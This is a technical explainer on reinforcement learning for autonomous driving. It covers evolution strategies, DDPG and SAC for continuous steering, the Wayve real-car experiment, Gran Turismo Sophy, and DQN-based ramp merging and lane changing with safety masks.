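Each generation had 64 candidates, and each candidate drove 16 times on different random tracks. For the controller without memory, scores varied by about 251 points between drives, so a weak candidate on an easy track could beat a good one on a hard track. Averaging 16 drives cuts that variation to about 63 points. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018), which evolved TORCS drivers, notes that a car's speed at each part of the circuit depends on where it started, so a good controller has to handle any entry speed. *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing* describes drivers that several times exploited weaknesses in the fitness function, and warns that a driver evolved on one track may have learned only that track.

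The search ran for 1,800 generations:

$$64 \times 16 \times 1{,}800 = 1{,}843{,}200 \text{ drives}$$

If every drive lasted the full 20 seconds, the total would be 10,240 hours, or about 1.2 years of driving, and 1.84 billion transitions. The actual total is somewhat lower because some drives end early. The 10,000 random drives for the other two networks add at most 56 hours.

That is 35 times as much driving time as Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA, and about 38,000 times the Stanford car's 16 minutes. The tasks differ a lot, but driving alone on an empty toy track is no harder than driving in a simulated town.

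The search used only a small part of the information in those 1.2 years. One generation produced about a million transitions, which the search reduced to 64 scores, one for every 16,000 transitions. Ha and Schmidhuber accepted this for simplicity. An evolution strategy needs only the total reward of each drive, and the drives are independent, so a machine with 64 processor cores can run them in parallel.

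In principle, the memory network could have replaced much of the driving in the game, because it predicts what the car would see next. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this on the shooting game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs, by evolving a controller entirely inside the network's predictions. With little randomness in the predictions, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than acting at random. It had learned to exploit a model in which the monsters never fired. With more randomness, it survived 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one, well above the 750 needed to solve it. Later learned world models take this idea much further.

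### Why gradients won

Backpropagation set more than 99.9% of the weights in Ha and Schmidhuber's driving network, and evolution set the other 867. Later work divided training between the two methods in a similar way.

CMA-ES scales poorly to larger networks because its matrix $C$ has an entry for every pair of weights. That is about 376,000 different numbers for 867 weights and 500 billion for a million. Simpler evolution strategies drop the matrix, but they still have to find by trial which way to move each weight. If a search tries $\lambda$ random changes to $n$ weights and combines them according to their scores, the alignment between the combined change and the best direction is about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. This holds when $\lambda$ is much smaller than $n$ and the scores have no noise. With 64 candidates, the alignment is 0.27 for 867 weights and 0.004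 for the 4.3 million weights of the vision network. Reaching 0.27 with the vision network would take about 5,000 times as many candidates, each of which has to be tested by driving.

Gradient methods avoid this because they experiment with the car's actions. A larger network still controls only the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, so the number of things to try stays the same. Once the learner knows which actions turned out well, backpropagation can compute how every weight contributed to the action at each step of the drive, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few more times.

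The $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$ estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because many changes to a large network have no effect on its driving and a search can make them without harm. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) describes a genetic algorithm that evolved the vision, memory and controller networks together on CarRacing, using only the driving score. To see what the vision network had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a second network to reconstruct the track from its codes. The reconstructions showed recognisable roads, which they did not when the codes came from a network with random weights. Selection for driving alone had therefore produced a useful way to compress images.

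Evolution also has an advantage when an action's consequences come late, because it scores the whole drive, and a mistake lowers the score by the same amount whether its effect comes after one second or fifteen. On Atari games, evolution strategies sometimes find tricks that gradient-based learners miss, and sometimes get stuck on poor ways of playing.

In 2025 and 2026, evolution plays at most a small role in training driving policies. The largest driving experiments, including GIGAFLOW, use PPO, a gradient method. The successors to the TORCS drivers also learn by gradients. For example, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes an agent that races from images without needing exact track layouts or its opponents' positions while it drives. Evolution remains useful for small controllers, for tuning the settings of other learning methods,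 and in hybrids. In one TORCS experiment, the evolutionary algorithm NEAT designed the network's structure and the gradient method DDPG then trained it. The combination learned faster and drove quicker laps than either method alone.

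## How do agents learn smooth steering with continuous actions?

A steering wheel can turn to any angle, but a value-based learner such as DQN picks from a short list of angles by comparing their Q-values. Suppose the list is 10° left, 5° left, straight, 5° right and 10° right, and the car enters a bend that needs 2° left. The car has to alternate between straight and 5° left to average 2°. At ten decisions a second, it changes the wheel angle up to eight times a second.

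*End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) compares a learner with discrete actions to one with continuous actions on the same TORCS track. On bends, the jumps between steering choices were visible in the path of the car with discrete actions, while the car with continuous actions drove a smooth curve.

A finer list of steering angles reduces the jerking, but the number of combinations grows quickly when there are several controls. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where only three settings per joint make 2,187 combinations. A car with 41 steering angles and 21 pedal positions has 861 combinations for the learner to try. A list also leaves out the fact that 3° lies between 2° and 4°. The learner could instead search the whole range for the best angle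 at every decision, but this is too slow with a large network.

### The deterministic policy gradient

Lillicrap and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a second network to replace the search for the best action. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), is an actor-critic method. The actor $\mu$ takes the state and outputs one action, such as a steering angle of 1.7°. The critic $Q$ takes the state and the action and estimates the Q-value. Because the angle is an input to the critic, backpropagation can compute how a small change in the angle would affect the Q-value.

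The aim is to find actor weights $\theta$ that make the average Q-value of the actor's own choices as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))\,\right]$$

A small change in a weight changes the action, and the change in the action changes the Q-value. The chain rule multiplies the two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\,\right]$$

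Suppose the car is 30 cm to the right of the lane centre and the actor steers 1° left. According to the critic, each further degree to the left would add 0.4 to the Q-value. Increasing one of the actor's weights by 1 would turn the wheel another 0.5° left and so add about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the Q-value, so the learner increases that weight slightly. It repeats this calculation for every weight, averaging over many states.

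The formula has no term for how changing the actor also changes where the car goes. David Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that the formula still gives the correct gradient if the states come from the current actor's driving. DDPG also learns from driving by earlier versions of the actor, so its gradient is approximate.

The actor adjusts its steering in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, so it learns badly when the slope of that estimate is wrong. If the critic overrates sharp steering, for example, the actor learns to steer sharply. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns that followed and found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and less accurate on hard ones.

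### How DDPG trains

DDPG repeats five steps for every decision the car makes:

1. Take the actor's action plus some random noise, and store the transition in a replay buffer that holds the latest million.
2. Draw 64 transitions at random from the buffer (16 when learning from images).
3. Compute a target for each one, $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, and adjust the critic to shrink $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$.
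4. Adjust the actor with the gradient above.
5. Move the *target networks* $Q'$ and $\mu'$, which are slow copies of the critic and actor, a small way towards the originals: $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau = 0.001$.

Consecutive transitions are nearly identical, so step 2 samples at random to mix driving from many stretches of road. This random sampling replaces NFQ's refitting on all its data, which Lillicrap and colleagues considered infeasible for large networks. A 2011 extension of NFQ to continuous actions had already used the same update rules as the deterministic policy gradient.

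In step 3, the actor's copy supplies the next action, so the learner doesn't have to search for the maximum in the Bellman equation. The slow copies keep the target steady, so errors in the critic's predictions build up less easily. With $\tau = 0.001$, it takes about 700 updates for half of a change in the critic to reach the targets. This delays learning, but Lillicrap and colleagues found that the extra stability more than made up for the delay.

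The noise in step 1 is correlated from one step to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \kappa\, x_t + \sigma\, \epsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the noise added to the action, $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random number, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random pushes, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the noise returns to zero. Independent noise would push the wheel left and right so quickly that the pushes would cancel out, and the car would shake without reaching new positions. With $\kappa = 0.15$, the value for most of their tasks, a push takes about four steps to fade by half, which is long enough for the car to drift to one side and for the agent to learn what happens there.

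Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated physics tasks and on the driving simulator TORCS, and changed only the exploration noise for TORCS. The driving reward was the car's speed along the track, with a penalty of 1 for each collision. Each run lasted at most 2.5 million steps, or about 69 hours of driving if a step takes 0.1 seconds.

| Version | Average TORCS score, five runs | Best score |
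|---|---|---|
| DDPG with measured positions and speeds | −393 | 1,840 |
| DDPG with images | −402 | 1,876 |
| Original algorithm, without target networks | −911 | 1,962 |

The averages are negative because some runs learned to complete a lap while others learned nothing sensible. The best scores are close, so the target networks seem to have made success more likely without making the best driver faster. Five runs per version is weak evidence even for that.

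### Wayve's car learns to follow a lane

A failed run in simulation wastes only computing time, but in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) ran DDPG on a real car at the company Wayve. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, had to follow the lane on a 250 m stretch of private road with a safety driver on board.

The learner received images from one camera on the car's roof, along with the car's speed and steering angle. The actor chose a steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller worked the throttle to reach that speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the rewards of an episode added up to the distance driven without help. Unlike the Stanford car's cost function, this reward did not require a map or a measurement of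 the car's position in the lane.

Kendall and colleagues first tuned the settings in a simulator with randomly generated country roads, where discrete steering again gave a jerky policy. They used the same kind of noise as Lillicrap and colleagues but with $\kappa = 0.6$, so each push faded by more than half in one step. They describe a trade-off between the benefit of noise for learning and the comfort of the safety driver, who can more easily anticipate small pushes that fade quickly. They set the noise to halve every 250 episodes, so it barely declined over the few dozen episodes on the road.

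Between episodes, the on-board computer ran 250 training updates while the safety driver steered the car back to the lane centre. The updates took about 25 seconds and the repositioning about 10. Training favoured transitions where the critic's error had been largest. The safety driver could undo an episode and restore the earlier weights, for example if another car needed the road.

The team trained one version on raw images and another on images compressed by a variational autoencoder, like the vision network in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*. The autoencoder was trained first on five episodes of random driving and then alongside the policy.

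| Driver | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Metres per intervention in the test | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| DDPG, raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| DDPG, compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

The car drove for only a small part of the 15 minutes. Covering 195.5 m takes 70 seconds at 10 km/h and under two and a half minutes at half that speed. The training distance was shorter than the road, so the successful test must have included at least 50 m on which the car had never trained.

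Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, so the gap between 11 and 35 episodes may partly be luck. The car also drove on only one short road, without traffic, at little more than a jogging pace.

### Compression and the short horizon

The compressor added little in the simulator, where DDPG learned from raw images within ten episodes. Kendall and colleagues attribute its benefit on the road to the greater visual complexity of real scenes. The amount of feedback probably also contributes. The learner received at most a few minutes of rewards on the road, while the compressor received an error for every pixel of every image, so it could learn what the road looks like before the car had driven well.

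Like Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder, it does not favour the parts of the image that matter for driving. Kendall and colleagues expect harder driving to need codes that are also shaped by the reward.

The learner also had a short horizon, with a discount factor of 0.9. At ten decisions a second, 90% of the weight on future rewards falls within the next 2.2 seconds, or about 6 m of road at 10 km/h. At that speed, a car with 20 m of clear road ahead has 99.95% of the value of a car that can drive forever. The critic therefore assigns almost the same value to a policy that fails after 20 m as to one that fails after 200 m, until the failure is close.

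A discount factor of 0.9 is harmless at 10 km/h, where a car usually leaves the lane because of how it steered in the last second or two, and it makes the critic easier to train. But a gentle stop from 50 km/h takes almost five seconds, and a reward at the end has less than 1% of its full weight, so a car trained this way would have little incentive to start braking.

Kendall and colleagues also warn that the learning signal weakens as the car improves. If the safety driver intervened once every 100 km at 50 km/h, the learner would get one intervention for every 72,000 decisions.

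### From DDPG to soft actor-critic

DDPG's actor always gives the same action in the same state, so engineers have to design its exploration by hand. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, an off-policy method whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. SAC maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

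where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the actor's choices are, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that spread is worth. On a wide, empty road many steering angles have nearly the same Q-value, so the actor can earn the entropy bonus by trying them all. Beside a wall, the wrong angle costs far more than the bonus, and the distribution narrows. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an ideal SAC policy would choose an action whose Q-value is 0.02 below the best about a seventh as often.

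*Soft Actor-Critic* reports that its algorithm, SAC, gets better results than DDPG and PPO and exceeds DDPG's sample efficiency "by a substantial margin". The follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), presents entropy as a source of both exploration and stability. SAC has since largely replaced DDPG in work on small cars and racing.

### Repeatable tests on small cars

Few laboratories can repeat Wayve's experiment, because it takes a full-size car and a private road. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for a $250 toy called a Donkey car. The car has a camera and drives round three miniature tracks, each about 7 m long and twice as wide as the car. The learner steers 20 times a second while a separate controller holds the speed at 0.5 m/s. The learner earns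 1 point per step, loses 10 for leaving the track, and succeeds if it completes three laps.

Viitala and colleagues ran each method five times on each track. Dreamer, which learns a model of what the car will see and trains inside it, mastered every track within five minutes of driving, or about 6,000 transitions. SAC with an image compressor also learned, but left the track almost twice as often during training. SAC on raw images learned nothing even in the simulator, although Wayve's DDPG had learned in simulation without a compressor. The two studies used different algorithms, networks and simulators, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

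The small tracks also make it easy to test a policy on a new track. Policies trained on the first track drove the other two perfectly, but those trained on the third, which has only sharp right-angle bends, earned less than 25% of the possible reward on the second. When SAC also controlled the speed, it averaged 4.92 seconds a lap on the first track, compared with 5.82 for a person using a joystick and 6.62 for an imitation-learning policy.

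Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, trained a faster car, a one-tenth-scale rally car limited to 4.5 m/s, to race round courses of up to 120 m indoors and outdoors. Nobody had to reset the car after a crash, because a scripted manoeuvre reversed it out. Training usually took less than 20 minutes, but the learner started with more help than the Donkey car had:

| Study | Vehicle | Practice on the vehicle | Help in advance |
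|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Full-size car, up to 10 km/h | 15 min including resets (196 m) | Settings tuned in a simulator |
| Viitala and colleagues, Dreamer | Toy car, 1.8 km/h | 5 min (about 150 m) | A controller that holds the speed |
| Stachowicz and colleagues | One-tenth-scale car, up to 16 km/h | Usually under 20 min | An image network trained on another robot's driving, one slow lap by a person, checkpoints, the reversing manoeuvre |

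Stachowicz and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on a small indoor course. The full system finished its first lap after 117 seconds of practice, and its best lap took 10.9 seconds. Without the slow lap, it finished its first lap after 239 seconds, and its best took 16.0 seconds. Without the pretrained network, it finished its first lap after 233 seconds, and its best took 12.7 seconds. A policy trained only on 15 minutes of recorded expert driving never completed a lap.

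The full system matched the time of a person who drove using the car's own camera (11.1 seconds), but an expert who drove while watching from outside took 7.3 seconds. On two of the five real courses, the system's best lap was faster than the outside expert's or within 3% of it. On the other three, it was 31% to 56% slower.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Racing tests continuous control at the limit of the tyres' grip, where a small steering error can ruin a corner. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy, trained for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Ten times a second, the agent chose a steering action and a combined throttle and brake action.

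Sophy learned with QR-SAC, a distributional variant of SAC. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, which hides the risk. Suppose a fast line through a corner returns 10 points on 15 laps out of 16 and −22 on the other, when the car hits the wall. The average is 8, the same as a safe line that always returns 8. Sophy's critic predicts 32 values spread across the range of possible returns, so its predictions for the two lines differ. The actor still maximises the average, but the critic learns more about how outcomes vary. Wurman and colleagues found that without this change Sophy would not have beaten the best human on Lago Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

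The final version of Sophy also computes each target from seven consecutive real rewards plus the critic's estimate, so one update carries the effect of a crash back seven decisions instead of one. To limit overestimation, Sophy trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

The game runs only in real time, so the team used 10 to 20 PlayStations with up to 20 cars on each. Sophy could get round the track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days to cut tenths of a second from its lap times, accumulating more than 45,000 hours of driving. That is about five years of driving, or 1.6 billion transitions, and roughly 180,000 times the training time of Wayve's car.

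Sophy beat a top human driver in a time trial on each of the three tracks, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. In team races against four of the world's best players, it lost 86–70 in July 2021 and won 104–52 that October, after its developers enlarged the network and improved the training. Sophy received the exact shape of the next six seconds of track and the exact positions of nearby cars, which human players must judge by eye. Versions retrained with reaction delays of up to 250 milliseconds still set superhuman lap times, so its faster reactions were not essential.

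Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) removed the track map from the driver's inputs in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*. Their actor gets a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and 17 readings that a real car could measure, such as its speed and acceleration. The critic still gets the exact shape of the track, which is harmless because only the actor drives after training. When they gave the critic images instead, performance dropped and one of five runs failed to learn.

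On each of three tracks, the agent was faster than the fastest of more than 130,000 human players in 94% to 100% of its laps. The training curves are measured in updates instead of hours on the track, so they cannot be compared with Sophy's 45,000 hours. The policy could not complete a lap at a time of day other than the one it had trained on, because the light was different. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* later added memory to the actor and raced it against other cars.

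### Keeping the wheel steady

Continuous actions make smooth steering possible, but an agent that chooses a new angle ten times a second can still jerk the wheel. Wurman and colleagues found that the champion Igor Fraga's inputs in one corner were much smoother than Sophy's. A reward for speed alone does not encourage smoother inputs.

Engineers therefore limit how fast the steering can change. Vasco and colleagues let the angle move by at most 3° per decision and penalise large changes and quick reversals. Stachowicz and colleagues allow only actions close to the previous one, because the steering motor smooths out rapid changes and the critic cannot learn the effect of a command the car never carries out.

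In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at Toyota Research Institute trained a distributional SAC agent in a professional simulator of a Lexus race car. They penalised it only for turning the wheel faster than any human driver had in their recordings. The agent still beat a professional driver's best lap on all four versions of the car, by 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. A single policy handled all four because it received the car's settings as an input, whereas Sophy's method requires a new policy for every combination of car and track.

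Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, also limit how fast the car may rotate and how far it may slide sideways. They give the agent a precomputed racing line to follow at first and later reward it for going faster, because an agent that explores continuous actions at random spends much of its time on unproductive driving.

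## How do agents learn to merge into traffic?

Unlike lane markings, other drivers react to the car. When it joins a busy road from a ramp, they may slow down to let it in, ignore it, or speed up to shut it out, depending partly on what it does. The car can measure their positions and speeds but not their intentions. Slowing down to wait for a gap doesn't always work, because the traffic may never leave one. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A robot that treats people as moving obstacles and never expects them to make room calculates that every path is blocked, so it stops.

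*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a ramp onto a main road where 4 m long cars drive at about 5 m/s (18 km/h), sometimes less than 2 m apart. A merging car cannot fit in unless another car opens a gap.

### A ramp merge as a decision problem

The merging car follows a fixed path and chooses its acceleration twice a second. It observes its own distance to the merge point, speed and acceleration, and the positions and speeds of up to four nearby cars. Of its seven actions, five change its acceleration by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s², one brakes hard at 4 m/s², and one sets the acceleration to zero. The reward is 1 for reaching a point 50 m past the merge and −1 for a collision. There is no time penalty, but the discount factor of 0.95 reduces the value of arriving later.

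The cars on the main road follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic engineers use for following the car ahead:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\dot v$ is the car's acceleration, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, and $s$ the gap to the car in front. The gap the driver wants, $s^*$, grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. Bouton and colleagues gave each driver a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. A driver yields if

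$$T_{\text{merging}} < c \times T_{\text{main}}$$

where the two times are how long the merging car and the driver's own car need to reach the merge point. A driver who yields treats the merging car as the car in front, so the IDM formula slows the driver's car down.

Suppose the merging car is 8 m from the merge point at 4 m/s, so it needs 2 seconds to reach it. The nearest car on the main road is 15 m away at 5 m/s and needs 3 seconds. Its driver yields if $c$ is above 2/3. The simulator draws $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance of yielding is one in three. If the merging car were going 5 m/s, it would need only 1.6 seconds, and the chance would rise to 47%. Speeding up therefore helps the merging car create a gap.

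The rewards determine how much risk is worth taking. If the car goes now and succeeds, it covers the remaining 58 m in about 23 decisions, and the bonus is worth $0.95^{23} = 0.31$. If it waits ten seconds for a safe gap, the bonus is worth 0.11. A crash would come after about four decisions and cost 0.81. With a crash probability $p$, going now is better when

$$0.31\,(1-p) - 0.81\,p > 0.11,$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 18%. Hardly any human driver would accept those odds to save ten seconds.

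### The deep Q-network

Bouton and colleagues trained the merging car with a deep Q-network, or DQN, a method that DeepMind introduced in 2013 for playing Atari games. The network takes the observation and outputs one Q-value for each action, so finding the best of seven actions only takes a comparison. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take the action with the highest Q-value or, with a small probability, a random one.
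2. Store the transition in a replay buffer.
3. Draw a small random batch of stored transitions and compute a target for each one, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a';\theta^-)$. If the transition ended the drive, the target is just the reward.
4. Adjust the weights $\theta$ to shrink $(y - Q(o,a;\theta))^2$.
5. Every so often, copy $\theta$ into $\theta^-$, the weights of the target network.

DDPG's replay buffer and target network come from DQN, but DDPG moves its target network slightly towards the original network at every step, while DQN keeps its own frozen between copies.

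The merging car's network has only about 3,300 weights. Training used three million transitions, or about 17 days of driving, and took 40 minutes of computing. When the car trained in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay on the ramp, because a car that doesn't move earns a reward of 0, while clumsy early attempts to merge tend to earn −1. The team fixed this with a curriculum that started with 5 to 12 cars on the 150 m main road and moved up to between 10 and 14.

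### Estimating who will yield

The cooperation level is hidden, but a driver's behaviour gives it away. At each step, Bouton and colleagues predict each driver's next position and speed twice, once assuming that the driver cooperates fully and once assuming that the driver ignores the merging car. Bayes' rule then shifts the probability $\theta_i$ that driver $i$ cooperates towards whichever prediction was closer:

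$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{P(o' \mid o, c_i = 1)\,\theta_i}{P(o' \mid o, c_i = 1)\,\theta_i + P(o' \mid o, c_i = 0)\,(1-\theta_i)}$$

The team assumed that speed predictions would be off by about 1 m/s. Based on speed alone, if the two predictions differ by 1 m/s each time and the driver keeps matching the cooperative one, the estimated probability that the driver is cooperative rises from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over two seconds. The DQN receives these probabilities as extra inputs.

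In a comparison over 1,000 merges in dense traffic, the DQN without the probabilities collided in 2% of merges. With them, it collided in about 0.6%, roughly the same as a DQN that received the true cooperation levels. The baseline, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates possible futures at every decision. It had no collisions when it was given every driver's cooperation level, but it often ran out of time on the ramp. When it used an assumed level instead, it collided in far more than 1% of merges. The DQN policies timed out less often than any version of the search.

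The estimates have an unrealistic advantage because they use the same driving formula that moves the simulated cars. A real driver who slows down to read a road sign would look cooperative.

### Crossings and blocked views

At a crossing without traffic lights, the car also has to judge when to go. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQNs in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the other cars follow IDM with some random variation. Their baseline was a time-to-collision rule, under which the car goes only if every approaching car, at its present speed, is more than a set time away. They chose the shortest time that gave no collisions. The DQN below chose only between waiting and going, and each test had 10,000 trials of at most 20 seconds.

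| Manoeuvre | Rule: success | Rule: average time | DQN: success | DQN: collisions | DQN: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.61% | 6.46 s | 99.96% | 0.04% | 4.63 s |
| Left turn | 99.70% | 6.97 s | 99.99% | 0.01% | 5.24 s |
| Left turn across two lanes | 99.42% | 7.59 s | 99.99% | 0.01% | 5.40 s |
| Straight across | 99.91% | 6.19 s | 99.78% | 0.01% | 4.63 s |
| Straight across six lanes, dense traffic | 39.20% | 12.55 s | 98.46% | 0.84% | 7.94 s |

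On the six-lane road, the rule got stuck waiting for every lane to clear and did little better than random choices, which succeeded 29.9% of the time. The DQN learned to set off when a car in a far lane would be gone before the agent reached that lane, and to pull out just behind a passing car. A collision rate of 0.84% is still one crash in about 120 crossings. Isele and colleagues used a harsher reward than the ramp study: 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds. Ignoring discounting, this reward makes it worth taking a crash risk of up to 4.5% to save ten seconds.

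A second DQN could accelerate, brake or hold its speed throughout the crossing. It needed an extra input and a million simulated crossings, while the first DQN, which had a simpler choice to make, needed 250,000 (at most 58 days of driving). The second DQN still did worse on most of the manoeuvres.

When obstacles hid part of the road, however, the wait-or-go DQN collided in 28% to 37% of trials because it had no way to get a better view. Adding a third action, creeping forward, raised success to 93% to 96% and cut collisions to 4% to 7%. A time-to-collision rule with hand-written creeping never collided, but it succeeded in only 83% to 88% of trials. The other cars could not brake in this test, so overlooking one was especially dangerous.

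The policies did not transfer well. A DQN trained on 25,000 right turns succeeded in 99.0% of right turns but only 58.7% of six-lane crossings.

### Choosing any acceleration

A DQN with seven actions has the same trouble as a steering learner with five angles: the best acceleration may lie between two options. Wang and Chan (2017), in *Formulation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture Toward Autonomous Driving for On-Ramp Merge*, proposed a value-based method that avoids the list by restricting the shape of the Q-function:

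$$Q(s,a) = A(s)\,\big(B(s) - a\big)^2 + C(s), \qquad A(s) < 0$$

Neural networks compute $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the state. For a fixed state, the Q-value is an upside-down parabola in the action $a$, with its peak at $a = B(s)$, so the learner needs neither a search nor a separate actor to find the best action. The proposal also included a recurrent network to summarise what the other cars had been doing, but the proposal had no experiments.

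In *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space*, Wang and Chan (2018) then dropped the recurrent network and trained the parabola in a simulated highway merge. The main-road cars could yield to the merging car or overtake it. The reward penalised hard acceleration, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and unsuitable speeds. Training lasted 1.6 million steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 44 hours of driving and 8,000 merges. The penalties shrank during training, but Wang and Chan report no success rate, collision rate or baseline, so it is unclear how well the car merged.

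The parabola also has only one peak, so it cannot represent two good options with a bad one between them. This is a problem in merging, where a car beside another can often speed up and go ahead or slow down and go behind, and both are better than staying alongside. Wang and Chan avoid the problem because their car has already picked its gap, and the network only has to match the gap's position and speed.

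### Safety checks for lane changes

All the DQNs that moved in dense traffic sometimes crashed. One remedy is to let the network choose only among actions that a separate program has verified as safe. In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) did this for a DQN that observed 13 numbers and changed lanes on simulated highways to stay close to a desired speed. They report that the DQN learned without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

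Krasowski, Wang and Althoff developed this approach further in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. For every other car, their program computes all the places the car could reach within its physical limits and the traffic rules. It plans a path for each lane change, adds an emergency stop at the end, and rejects the action if the path could overlap with any of those places. If no action passes, a cruise controller that keeps a provably safe distance takes over.

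The program passes its verdict to the policy as a *mask*, which is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. The policy then picks only among the safe actions:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m_b\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the policy gives 50% to moving left, 30% to staying and 20% to moving right, and the mask blocks moving left, the probabilities become 60% for staying and 40% for moving right.

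The traffic came from five hours of recordings on German motorways. The researchers removed one car from each recording, put their agent in its place, and gave it about 12 seconds to reach the spot where the human driver had ended up. They trained the agent with PPO, which reached the goal more often than DQN in a preliminary comparison without the mask (93.5% against 89.7%).

| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Collisions |
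|---|---|---|---|
| Without mask | Without mask | 95.0% to 97.1% | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| With mask | With mask | 75.4% to 87.5% | 0% |
| Without mask | With mask | about 87% | 0% |
| With mask | Without mask | 25% to 62% lower than without the mask in training | 23% to 27% |

The result in the last row occurs because an agent that trains with the mask never crashes, so it never learns which actions lead to crashes. Training with the mask took a third as many steps as training without it, but about 16 times as much computing time. An agent trained in simulation without the mask, which was then added afterwards, did as well as the best agent trained with it.

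The figure of zero collisions excludes those that other cars caused, such as a recorded car hitting the agent from behind, since a recorded car cannot brake in response. The mask also makes the car cautious in dense traffic, because the other cars might reach most of the road. Krasowski and colleagues require a gap of 0.32 seconds of travel between two cars at the same speed, which is 1.6 m at 5 m/s. With that gap in front and behind, a 4 m car would need an opening of 7.2 m, so it would freeze again on the ramp with 2 m gaps unless another driver made room.

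*A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks* (Ran, Liang and Liu, 2025) combines a DQN with safety constraints and a replay buffer that favours informative transitions, for lane changes in dense highway traffic.

### Learning from whole drives

Value-based methods depend on the Bellman equation, which assumes that the current state contains everything that matters for the future. Other drivers' hidden intentions break that assumption. Policy-gradient methods can avoid it by using only the return from whole drives to adjust a policy that assigns a probability to each action.

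Let $\tau$ be one complete drive, $R(\tau)$ its return, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ its probability when a policy with weights $\theta$ is driving. The aim is to maximise the average return:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

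The probability of a drive is a long product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each thing that happened next. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. What remains is the *score-function estimator*:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

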